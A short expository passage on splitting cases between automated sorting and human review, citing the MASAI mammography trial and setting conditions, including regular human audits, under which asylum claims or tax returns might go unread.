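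Sorting doesn't have to give each case either full human attention or none. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did fewer readings and found more cancers, though at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. This is the best-tested form of sorting in medicine, and it suits work in which a single reading takes seconds. Where even a brief look takes much longer, as with an asylum claim or a tax return whose receipts an official has to request by post, leaving some cases unread can be reasonable if the program's errors cluster near the cut-off, the time saved goes to the difficult files, and people regularly examine some of the files the program classified with high confidence.
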